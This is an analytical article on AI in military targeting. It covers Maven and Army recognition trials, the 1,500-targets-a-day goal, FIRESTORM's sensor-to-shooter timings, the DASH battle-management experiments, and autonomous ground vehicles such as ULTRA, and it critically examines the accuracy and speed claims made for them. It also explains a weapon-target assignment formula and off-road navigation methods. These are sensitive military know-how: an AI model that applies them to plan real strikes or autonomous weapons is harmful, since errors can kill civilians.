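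Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter, who commands the U.S. Army's long-range fires headquarters in Europe, hopes to acquire more capable uncrewed decoys to draw enemy fire, according to *US-NATO exercise rehearses taking out 1,500 targets a day* (Defense One, 2026). *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) describes deception as an emerging main task for the Army's uncrewed systems. Opponents will probably use more decoys too, so a detector that performs well against today's vehicles will encounter more objects built to trigger it.

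Civilian vehicles pose two separate problems. The software may mistake a pipe truck for a launcher, and better training images can help with that. Fighters may also travel in an ordinary pickup truck. More training images wouldn't help in that case, because staff still wouldn't know who was inside even if the software classified the truck correctly.

### Published accuracy figures and the Army's trials

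The few public accuracy figures from the field are old. In December 2017, Maven's first algorithm was deployed to the Middle East to identify people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. A few days into the trial, it was right about 60 percent of the time, according to a Defense One article reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). After just over a week and several software updates, the figure was about 80 percent, which Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also cites. The improvement shows how much a model can gain from data collected where it will be used. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret further because it could refer to the share of objects found or the share of labels that were correct.

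The other figures come from Bloomberg in early 2024, as relayed by the news platform Nordot. Soldiers working with various types of images correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's software, which fell to 30 percent in snow. These figures seem to measure recall rather than precision, although the summary is unclear, and they don't show how many false alerts there were. They are also poor evidence of how well the software works in 2026. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, and at that pace the developers would have completed about ten more cycles since Bloomberg published.

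Newer trials have produced descriptions but hardly any numbers. The Army calls the technology "aided target recognition" because the software helps a soldier, who makes the decision. Some forms of it predate Maven. The C5ISR Center was among the first to develop and field such tools during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*.

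Since 2019, the center has worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to put the technology on small drones. In 2025 they tried it at Project Convergence, a large Army experiment in California. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes drones that took off, searched an area and sent back detections without further human action. Sgt. Brian Ward, a squad leader, called it a game changer, especially if soldiers could choose which detection to nominate for attack. The program's lead at the center said the technology had "not yet been fielded". He presumably meant on small drones, since it had already been used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

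Army leaders were less enthusiastic that October about using AI to scan the battlefield for artillery, and said the technology was nowhere near what it needed to be, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). Breaking Defense later reported that the software at Ivy Sting had identified one target, and that Ellis hoped it would learn to tell several apart. That is harder and more useful, because an enemy column contains fuel trucks and ambulances as well as tanks.

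In 2026, the C5ISR Center worked with an operational unit to adapt the software to new drone missions, and soldiers told the engineers what worked. ExecutiveGov reports that the center trains its models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged vehicles in poor conditions. The engineers are pairing the recognition software with software that lets groups of drones work together before the next step, a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The training method addresses the failures with snow and new terrain, but the Army has not said how many targets the software found in the 2026 trial or how many false alerts it gave. The Yuma test could provide those figures, but because the range is in a desert, it would not show how well the software works in snow.

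### Dynamic Front 2026

On February 12, 2026, officers briefed reporters on Dynamic Front, an annual exercise in which NATO armies practice long-range strikes together. The 2026 exercise involved 23 nations at nine training areas in five countries. Brig. Gen. Carpenter said that his command must be able to "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, according to the Army's transcript, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026). Maintaining custody of a target means tracking it without a break.

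News reports differ on what the figure of 1,500 targets a day represents. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) introduces it as a projection informed by the war in Ukraine, while according to Defense One's headline, the exercise rehearsed strikes on that many. In the transcript, the figure Carpenter drew from Ukraine was a different one, the 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones that his forces should be able to stop each day. He described the 1,500 targets as a goal, chosen to achieve dominance over an enemy, and nobody at the briefing claimed that the exercise had reached it.

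Processing 1,500 targets a day is a very high goal. The Army's artillery school teaches that a corps-level cell can handle about 13 or 14 a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose remarks were published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. Stanley said that American forces executed more than 1,000 a day in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, but he also gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, which averages about 342 a day. At 1,500 a day, the system would process a target about every 58 seconds around the clock. If the software had the 31 percent precision of the invented example, it would have to produce about 4,800 alerts a day to find 1,500 real military vehicles.

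Col. Jeff Pickler, Carpenter's deputy, said that such numbers were "beyond the human scope" and that the answer was AI and automation. His team was developing its own system, which was still in beta. Dagens reports that soldiers tested it during Dynamic Front. The transcript is less clear on this point. In it, Carpenter said that Dynamic Front was not one of the exercises his command used for experiments.

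Besides recognizing vehicles in pictures, the system can link shipping activity, power cuts and supply deliveries from separate reports to flag possible military preparations, according to Dagens. Errors in this kind of analysis are harder to count because there may be no vehicle to inspect.

When a reporter asked how the team trained its models, Pickler said that people still checked the work at several steps and that the team had had to retool some things. If the system and a room of analysts were given the same 100 target sets, he wanted "between 90 to 95% concurrence", but he did not say how close the system had come.

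Agreement between the software and experienced analysts is reasonable to measure early on, because measuring it takes few resources and a system that constantly contradicts those analysts probably has something wrong with it. But agreement differs from accuracy, which is how often an answer matches the facts. If an inflatable tank deceives both the analysts and the software, they agree but are both wrong.

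Software can agree with analysts much more often than it is right. Suppose analysts are right 84 percent of the time, which is Bloomberg's figure for soldiers and tanks, and the software agrees with them on 95 percent of objects. The software's accuracy could then be anywhere from 79 percent, if the analysts are right in every disagreement, to 89 percent, if the software is. The agreement figure alone can't show which of the two is more accurate. If developers keep adjusting the software to raise agreement, they also train it to repeat the analysts' mistakes.

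A program can also easily reach high agreement with analysts when most objects are of no interest. If analysts marked 150 of the 10,000 objects in the invented example, a program that marked nothing would still agree with them on 98.5 percent of the objects. This matters less if Pickler's target sets contain only objects that someone has already nominated, but he didn't say whether they do.

Analysts also get tired. MilitarySpot's *Army soldiers test new sensor capabilities* reports that Army researchers limit how many images they show soldiers when testing new sensors, because performance breaks down when people concentrate on one task for too long. Analysts would therefore apply a different standard at the end of a long shift than in the morning.

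To measure accuracy, testers need to know what was really there. At Warden, a May 2026 test of equipment for detecting and stopping small drones, the C5ISR Center compared the data that 17 companies submitted from their systems with the drones' actual flight paths, according to EIN Presswire's *Army-Industry Collaboration Advances Counter-UAS Technology*. Organizers of a ground exercise can do the same, since they know where they put the vehicles and decoys. Pickler plans to validate his system in 2027, when Dynamic Front merges with Arcane Thunder, an exercise meant for experiments. With a record of where everything stood, his team could report precision and recall as well as concurrence.

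## Software that turns a detection into an order to fire

Once an analyst has confirmed that a marked vehicle is a rocket launcher, the staff still have to get its position to a commander, choose a weapon, obtain approval and send an order to a unit that can fire. Much of this work is clerical. Staff copy coordinates from one screen to another, call the artillery to ask which battery is in range, and call again to check that nobody else is about to fire at the same vehicle. A decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes, can do most of this clerical work. Some of these systems also recommend which weapon to use, a judgment on which competent officers can disagree.

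### A target's path through Maven

The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System with at least 21 software and AI companies, according to Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a June 2023 exercise. Palantir became the main supplier of the screens and the workflow software, which passes requests from one person to the next.

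When a satellite photographs the launcher, the picture arrives in Maven along with data from other sensors. This helps the Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes, because they otherwise have no easy access to satellite images. A user chooses which recognition algorithms to run, and the software highlights pictures for an intelligence analyst to review. If the algorithms miss a launcher, the analyst may never see it, because analysts have little time for pictures without highlights. Operators have sometimes switched an algorithm off after noticing that its accuracy had dropped.

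If the analyst agrees that the picture shows a launcher, the request goes to the people who choose targets. They can see the launcher and friendly forces on one map. Once they match a munition to the launcher and grant permission, the request goes to a firing unit. Analysts then examine the damage and can store their assessment in the same system. Without Maven, staffs do all of this by hand.

The software also limits what each user sees according to role and security clearance. An allied officer could, for example, see where the launcher is without learning which satellite found it. The feature helped NATO members take part in an exercise in 2023.

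The approvals still follow Army doctrine. The time saved presumably comes from the handovers, since each person receives the picture and position with the request and doesn't have to ask for them. Probasco leaves out the technical details because American forces use the system in operations.

At African Lion 2026, operators could also question Maven in ordinary English. CBS News, citing unnamed military and industry sources, reported that this interface relies on Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon had by then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. Claude helps users search and summarize what Lt. Col. Leonguerrero called "an ocean of data".

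An officer might ask the software which batteries within range of the launcher have guided shells left. Finding out used to take several telephone calls, so the software could save a lot of time. But an answer that left out a battery would still look complete, and the officer would find the omission only by checking the records.

CBS News says that Maven helps determine what to target, but doesn't say which part of the system does this. It does not report that the model chose the target or the weapon in the three-minute drill. The public also doesn't know which questions the staff asked, how many answers were wrong, or whether any of the summaries were part of the case for a strike.

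### Choosing a weapon as an optimization problem

With one launcher and one battery in range, there is little to choose. With many targets and many weapons, a staff has to decide which weapon goes to which target, and mathematicians write this as an optimization problem. The goal is to minimize

Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

where

- j runs over the targets and i over the weapons;
- V_j is the value of target j, a number the staff choose to express how much they want to destroy it;
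- p_ij is the probability that weapon i destroys target j if a unit fires it at that target;
- x_ij is 1 if the staff send weapon i to target j, and 0 if they don't;
- Σ_j means adding over all targets, and Π_i means multiplying over all weapons.

Each weapon can go to one target at most, so for every weapon i the x_ij must add up to 0 or 1. The term 1 − p_ij is the chance that target j survives weapon i. If the staff send that weapon elsewhere, the exponent is 0, so the term becomes 1 and doesn't change the product. The product is the chance that the target survives everything fired at it, if one weapon's success doesn't affect another's. Multiplying each target's product by its value V_j and adding up the results gives the expected surviving value of all the targets.

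In a made-up case, the targets are a launcher worth 10 and a radar worth 6. Weapon A destroys the launcher with probability 0.9 and the radar with probability 0.8. Weapon B destroys the launcher with probability 0.5 and the radar with probability 0.1. Holding a weapon back can only increase the target value expected to survive, so both are fired, and there are four ways to assign them to the targets.

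| Weapon A goes to | Weapon B goes to | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Radar | 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.4 |
| Radar | Launcher | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.2 |
| Launcher | Launcher | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 |
| Radar | Radar | 10 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 11.08 |

Sending A to the radar and B to the launcher leaves 6.2, the least of any assignment, because B is nearly useless against the radar but has a fair chance of destroying the launcher. Many people would instead send the better weapon to the more valuable target, which leaves 6.4.

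The margin is thin, though. If the staff had valued the launcher at 11 instead of 10, sending A to the launcher and B to the radar would have won by 6.5 to 6.7. Nobody can measure a launcher's value to within 10 percent, so the choice between the plans depends on a guess. The plans also differ in risk, which the average doesn't show. The launcher survives half the time under the winning plan, compared with one time in ten if A goes to it. A commander whose troops are within the launcher's range might reasonably prefer the plan with the worse score, but if the software displays only its top recommendation, the commander can't see how close the alternative was.

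The formula doesn't account for civilians, time or the cost of ammunition, but developers can add them as terms or prohibitions. If the radar stands beside a school and A's warhead is too large to use there, they can fix the x_ij for that pairing at 0, and the best remaining plan leaves 6.4. But the formula treats every object on the list as worth destroying, so people have to decide whether each target is valid before adding it.

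Two weapons can be assigned to two targets in nine ways, counting plans that hold one or both weapons back. With ten of each, there are about 26 billion ways. For large cases, programs often use shortcuts that find a good plan without proving it is the best. People use rules of thumb, and a computer's advantage over people should grow with the number of targets.

### FIRESTORM at Project Convergence 2020

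In late summer 2020, the U.S. Army tried FIRESTORM, software that matches weapons to targets, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The event, Project Convergence 2020, was the first of a planned annual series. After weeks of preparation, it ended with demonstrations for senior officers and reporters on September 21 and 23.

C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement that began with satellites photographing the range. The images went to a ground station in Washington State, where a program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and identified targets. The results appeared on a digital map showing friendly and enemy forces. FIRESTORM then recommended a prototype long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. Operators approved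 the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away. In some other engagements, operators first sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found. One official said Prometheus's accuracy was still improving.

FIRESTORM also checked that two units weren't about to fire at the same target, which operators would otherwise have done by telephone. In AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), program manager Ketula Patel described its method as a decision tree, a series of branching questions that leads to a recommendation. In 2020 the system had only one decision node. Patel said that choosing the best weapon mattered as well as speed, but that her team had no numbers yet on how much better the choices were. The team planned to run simulations in fiscal year 2022 to find out. The published results from Yuma therefore cover how fast FIRESTORM made recommendations,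 but not whether an experienced artillery officer would have made better ones.

Army officials claimed that the sensor-to-shooter time, from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage, had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNET. It also reported that the result depended on the quality of the network and on how many relays the data passed through. Before the final demonstrations, Gen. Mike Murray, who headed Army Futures Command, had given a similar figure for the process from satellite to shots fired, which ends later than the order to engage. "We have some success doing that in less than 20 seconds", he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. "Some success" suggests that other attempts took longer.

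Twenty seconds was also the time to beat for a successful demonstration, according to *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (U.S. Army, 2020). Roque, one of the reporters at Yuma, writes in *Lessons learned* (2020) that the Army "seemingly achieved" the goal, and that the chain of events was at times hard to follow. Stars and Stripes (2020) describes an engagement on September 21 that took less than a minute from a satellite's detection to the cannon firing, including a commander's decision to strike.

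U.S. Army (2020), an article on the ground vehicles at the event, reports that earlier technology took almost 20 minutes to get data back to the soldier and that FIRESTORM could do so in 32 seconds. AFCEA repeats the 32-second figure. If FIRESTORM alone needed 32 seconds, the whole chain cannot have taken 20 seconds in the same run, so the two figures must describe different runs or different intervals. None of these accounts gives the number of runs, the average time or the source of the 20-minute baseline.

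C4ISRNET's one physical comparison is that the staff sent the order in less time than the shell took to reach its target. Even at an average of a kilometer a second, which is faster than howitzer shells travel, a shell would need 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometers. The comparison is therefore equally consistent with the order taking 20 seconds or 32.

C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* explains two misses that reporters saw on the last day. In the first, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and sent another drone the order to drop a glide bomb, which the Gray Eagle was to guide over the Army's network. The connection failed and the bomb missed. In the second, a shell from the prototype cannon landed right next to its target and didn't explode. The Army was firing live-explosive shells of that type at targets for the first time. Roque reports "multiple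 misfires" and rising tension among the spectators, who began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure.

Both failures came after the order to engage, when C4ISRNET's timing had already ended, so a strike with a dud shell can still count as a 20-second success. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, said its purpose was to move information faster between the sensor and the weapon. By that standard, the dud matters little and the lost connection matters more, because the Army was there to test moving data.

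Engineers struggled with the network throughout. They constantly rewrote code and had particular trouble connecting ground equipment to aircraft. Murray said the Army had designed the network for a brigade, not for an event like this one, and that it had worked only after tremendous effort. The staff had expected to retype data between certain systems, but the engineers managed to connect them directly.

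The recognition software was also brittle, even though the Army had trained it on more than 3.5 million vehicle images. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy told reporters that they might have seen the fourth repetition and should "come back when there's 400". According to AFCEA, soldiers would first use FIRESTORM in 2021, so the operators in 2020 probably knew it better than ordinary troops would. Gen. Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, called it a prototype that wasn't mature enough to become a formal program.

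The Army has kept working to connect its systems. In its Ivy Sting exercises, the 4th Infantry Division has been trying out Next Generation Command and Control, software meant to give a division's artillery, intelligence and supply staffs access to the same data.

### Scarlet Dragon from 2020 to 2025

The 18th Airborne Corps took a slower approach to Maven, repeating its Scarlet Dragon exercise and changing the software between rounds. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Late that year, after an algorithm had found the inflatable tank in a satellite image, the staff passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. In August 2024, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said that this "digital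 target pass" had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, and that the corps could now do it in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

That is more than 700 times as fast, but the 12-hour baseline came from a first attempt. Soldiers and Marines were linking a satellite image, an algorithm and a launcher in a new way, and probably spent much of that time getting their systems to exchange data. An experienced staff with a radio could have read out the tank's coordinates in minutes. The figure also covers only the pass, which is one part of the kill chain, and leaves out the approval.

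The corps got there through 90-day development cycles. At the start of each, Col. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer in charge of AI for the corps's artillery, gave the developers goals instead of fixed requirements. Sometimes the program gave two companies the same task to compare their approaches. Soldiers then used the developers' work in an exercise that started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the software and noted which features frustrated them. Probasco writes that Gen. Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficient the targeting was rather than by whether the developers had finished a planned feature. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously, but its results are not public.

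Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. She calls the Iraq cell "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history", but doesn't say whether the corps matched its speed, daily output or accuracy. The 2,000 may include much of the operations center around the cell, while the 20 leave out the company engineers and whoever ran the satellites. The Iraq staff also worked for weeks against an enemy who was trying to hide. The corps may well need far fewer people than its predecessors did, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is unreliable.

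Army leaders hope to go much further. Probasco reports that they want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. C4ISRNET describes this as helping one commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Choosing a target and dismissing one both count as decisions, so the goal is not 1,000 strikes. If the alerts were as unreliable as in the invented example, where 31 percent were right, about 690 of the 1,000 decisions should be dismissals. Neither Probasco nor C4ISRNET claims that the corps has reached this goal.

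By late 2025 the corps was holding Scarlet Dragon three times a year. In the December exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, soldiers loaded a truck-mounted rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft, drove it off and practiced a quick fire mission with targeting data from Maven. The exercise also tested whether troops on the ground could get earlier warning if radars and air defense vehicles tracked helicopters and drones and sent their positions to the corps's headquarters.

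The Department of War gives no times for any of this. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, who works on satellite imagery for the corps, said he liked Scarlet Dragon because it has no defined timelines or deliverables. That freedom suits software developers, but it makes rounds hard to compare. The corps planned to take the series to Japan in 2026 as part of Yama Sakura, an annual exercise with Japanese ground forces.

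### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has published something closer to a controlled comparison. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas under the name DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, teams of programmers worked next to air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, and had up to two weeks to build software for one kind of decision. Evaluators then compared how the battle managers did with and without the software.

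In the April 2025 experiment, the software had to suggest which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without help, then through a similar but not identical one with the new tools. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

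This comparison is much stronger evidence than an officer's recollection of how long things used to take, because it has a baseline from similar crews on similar problems. But the crews worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

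The July experiment tested weapon pairing, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to the release, accuracy matched human performance, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and someone would have to identify them.

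Maj. Gen. Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People had written three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. It therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per second and finished its set about 120 times faster. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. It takes an expert to notice such mistakes, and the eight seconds don't include the expert's time. He attributed the errors to the two-week deadline and expected later versions to make fewer.

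In September the task was to write complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Col. John Ohlund, who by then led the project, described the software as "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent would still leave almost two minutes, which doesn't quite match the reported time of under a minute.

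The Air Force's experimental design contributed a lot to the gap between 97 and 48 percent, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. In a war, someone would have to repeat this preparation whenever the data changed.

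The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical people, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. A fairer test would include an experienced planning staff working on familiar problems. The software might still be faster, but it would be surprising if half of that staff's plans failed.

The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organizers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described in the July experiment's plans. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant statements that a language model presents as fact), but he warned that they remain a risk with models that haven't learned military jargon and acronyms. He told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. His team counts writing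 courses of action as one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week event called MASH. One program suggested actions against a target, another ranked weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies wrote the programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. This is a gain in throughput, but his team had also had a week's practice. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports his remarks but gives no error rates.

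Error rates matter more when programs use one another's output. If each of three programs were right 97 percent of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoiled the plan, about 91 percent of plans would be sound. If each were right 90 percent of the time, about 73 percent would be sound, and at 70 percent each, about 34 percent. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. In MASH, battle managers were there partly to look for faults in the software's logic, and programmers sitting behind them made changes as they went.

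Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still going on but early trends showed much faster decisions, as before (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September on an event in which a Space Force officer led the crew, and again gave no speeds or error rates. Researchers had collected data on the operators' workload. The Air Force intends to move the tools that pass these trials onto classified networks, where crews would use them in real operations.

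## Robotic ground vehicles and armed drones in exercises

Software can recommend a weapon in seconds, but a sensor must first get close enough to find the target, and the weapon must be within range. Soldiers at the front have traditionally done much of this work, and armies now use exercises to test ground robots and armed drones in their place. Manufacturers call most of these machines autonomous, although a machine can do one task by itself and still need a person for the next.

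### Autonomy by function

During African Lion 2026, a vehicle named ULTRA drove itself across the Moroccan desert with a machine gun on its roof. The operator chose its destination with a few clicks on a laptop, CBS News reported, but a person still operated the gun by remote control.

Developers can automate driving, searching for targets, identifying them, aiming and firing separately. The table compares four examples from 2026: ULTRA; the Gereon scout robots that a British brigade took to Kenya, where they supplied data to the army's targeting network, ASGARD; a South Korean drill in which drones found a target for a mortar; and a drone strike on a truck in California, filmed by the American start-up Scout AI (2026).

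| System | Driving or flying | Searching | Identifying | Aiming | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA with machine gun | Software | Not reported | Not reported | Person, remotely | Person, remotely |
| Gereon scout robot | Not reported | Robot's sensors, software's share not reported | ASGARD's software assists | Robot unarmed | Robot unarmed |
| South Korean drones and mortar | Generally one operator per drone | Drone's camera, software's share not reported | Not reported | Mortar crew, presumably | Mortar crew, on a commander's order |
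| Scout AI's drone | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software, after a person approved the plan |

Manufacturers publicize autonomous driving most, but errors in identifying targets are more serious because they can kill civilians, whereas a driving error usually results in the loss of a vehicle. For three of the four systems, the public doesn't know how much of the target identification the software did. In ULTRA's case, the person operating the gun must at least have made the final decision about what was a target.

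### How a vehicle drives itself on rough ground

Military vehicles often lack the lane markings, signs and detailed maps that self-driving cars rely on, and may also have no GPS signal, as DARPA's *Pushing the edge of what's possible for off-road autonomy* (2025) points out. The agency's RACER program developed software for these conditions, and Overland AI, the Seattle company that makes ULTRA, grew out of the program.

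The vehicle first has to sense the ground. Most designs combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a research vehicle for fast off-road driving that uses lidar to measure elevation and detect obstacles, and a camera to recognize vegetation, surface types, and terrain beyond the lidar's range. The software estimates the truck's motion without camera images, because they can blur at high speed.

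It then turns the measurements into a map, usually a grid that moves with the vehicle. In *Hybrid Terrain-Aware Path Planning* (2025), each cell is 10 centimeters wide and holds one elevation. Another program classifies the soil from images, and the planner combines soil, slope and the vehicle's tilt into a penalty for crossing the cell. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) uses a simpler method that marks each cell as free or blocked.

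Finally, a global planner looks for the route to the destination with the lowest total penalty, and a local planner turns the next stretch of it into speed and steering commands. For example, the direct route might cross 40 meters of mud at 3 penalty points a meter, for a total of 120, while a detour follows 70 meters of firm track at 1 point a meter, for a total of 70. The vehicle takes the detour. As it moves, its sensors cover more ground, and it updates the penalties and plans again.

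A ground robot's route depends on how well its map rates the terrain. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) tested a robot whose map registered only obstacles above a certain height. The map rated smooth concrete and rough grass the same, so the robot drove straight over the grass. The paper's own method adds ratings that the robot learns by driving over different surfaces. A height-based map can also lead a robot to treat tall grass as a wall if the grass exceeds the limit.

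All this has to happen quickly. AlphaTruck rebuilds its elevation map ten times a second. ULTRA's top speed is 35 miles an hour, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*. At that speed and mapping rate, a vehicle would travel about 1.6 meters between maps.

Flying is easier to automate than driving. A drone above the trees and power lines can usually go straight to its destination, but a ground vehicle has to judge every meter of terrain from a low viewpoint, which makes ditches harder to see than walls. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, adapted software for road vehicles to large dump trucks and found gaps in every part of it, from sensing to steering. Building sites have airborne dust, ground that keeps changing, and objects not found on roads. Battlefields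 have all of these, along with obstacles that an enemy dug to stop vehicles.

The software on RACER's vehicles can adapt to new terrain in roughly a day, while earlier systems needed weeks of retraining, DARPA told ExecutiveGov. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, used the program's heavy vehicle to demonstrate breaching, which means opening a path through obstacles, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). In academic tests, the planner that accounts for soil ran on dirt and grass over only 50 to 80 meters, while a scout robot may have to cover 10 kilometers or more.

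### Why jamming encourages more automation

A remote-controlled robot depends on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back, so an enemy can make it useless by jamming the link. If software does the driving, the vehicle can continue to its destination without the link. Jamming GPS won't necessarily stop it either, since Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes RACER as one of the efforts to navigate without satellites.

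Unlike the driving software, a roof-mounted gun that a person has to aim and fire remotely stops working when the link fails, perhaps just as the vehicle arrives where it is most needed. Each function that a developer automates makes the remaining remote-controlled ones look like the weak point, so a buyer who has paid for a self-driving vehicle has a reason to ask for a gun that fires itself. Byron Boots, the head of Overland AI, says in a company release that places without communications "are not an edge case for the Marine Corps". He was talking about driving software, but the same reasoning applies to the gun. Tim Bishop, the company's director of business development, told CBS News that it would be technically possible for the machine to decide when to open fire.

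Small attack drones have gone further in this direction. The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive into it. In a paper for the German parliament, ARX Robotics (2025), the maker of the Gereon, lists autonomous flight, autonomous target confirmation and resistance to electronic warfare among the HX-2's features.

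Armies have other ways to deal with jamming besides letting a gun fire on its own. A drone overhead can relay the signal, an optical fiber can replace the radio, or the gun can hold fire until the link returns. But relays are easy to shoot down, fibers break, and people may die while the gun is not firing. Jamming is also a problem for a gun that fires on its own, because it can block a supervisor's order to stop.

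### ULTRA at African Lion 2026

Overland AI took two ULTRA vehicles to the Cap Draa training area and taught American soldiers and Marines to use them. In a counterattack drill, one vehicle provided covering fire with its remote-controlled gun. The other fired a line of explosive charges across a coiled-wire barrier to clear a path for soldiers on foot. In a defensive drill, a single vehicle laid an obstacle of XM204 munitions, a type of mine. MilitaryLeak's *Overland AI Demos Combat Capabilities with Autonomous Ground Vehicles During African Lion* (2026), which reproduces the company's account, adds that the vehicles got past berms, tank walls, ditches and minefields.

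Armies automated firing, in a crude sense, long before they could automate driving. An ordinary mine explodes when something sets it off, without anyone making a decision at that moment.

The company says that the vehicles were ready within 24 hours of reaching the desert and that soldiers learned within hours to plan missions and direct several vehicles at once. Neither the company's account nor CBS News reports how often the vehicles got stuck, how often a person had to take over driving, or whether anyone jammed them.

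First Lt. Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one drill. He told CBS News that breaching is among the most dangerous jobs in an army and that robots would "undoubtedly" save lives. He is probably right that fewer soldiers would have to stand in front of the wire. If 40 people normally work within range of enemy guns during a breach, keeping most of them back is a large gain, even if they are all still needed elsewhere.

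The ratio is a much weaker measure of manpower. CBS News doesn't list the 40 posts, and the two robots needed at least one operator, as well as mechanics and people to load the explosives. Soldiers on foot still took part in the drill, and nobody was shooting back. If a mine disables the breaching vehicle in the gap, soldiers have to drag it out or find another way through, so a careful commander would keep a team ready.

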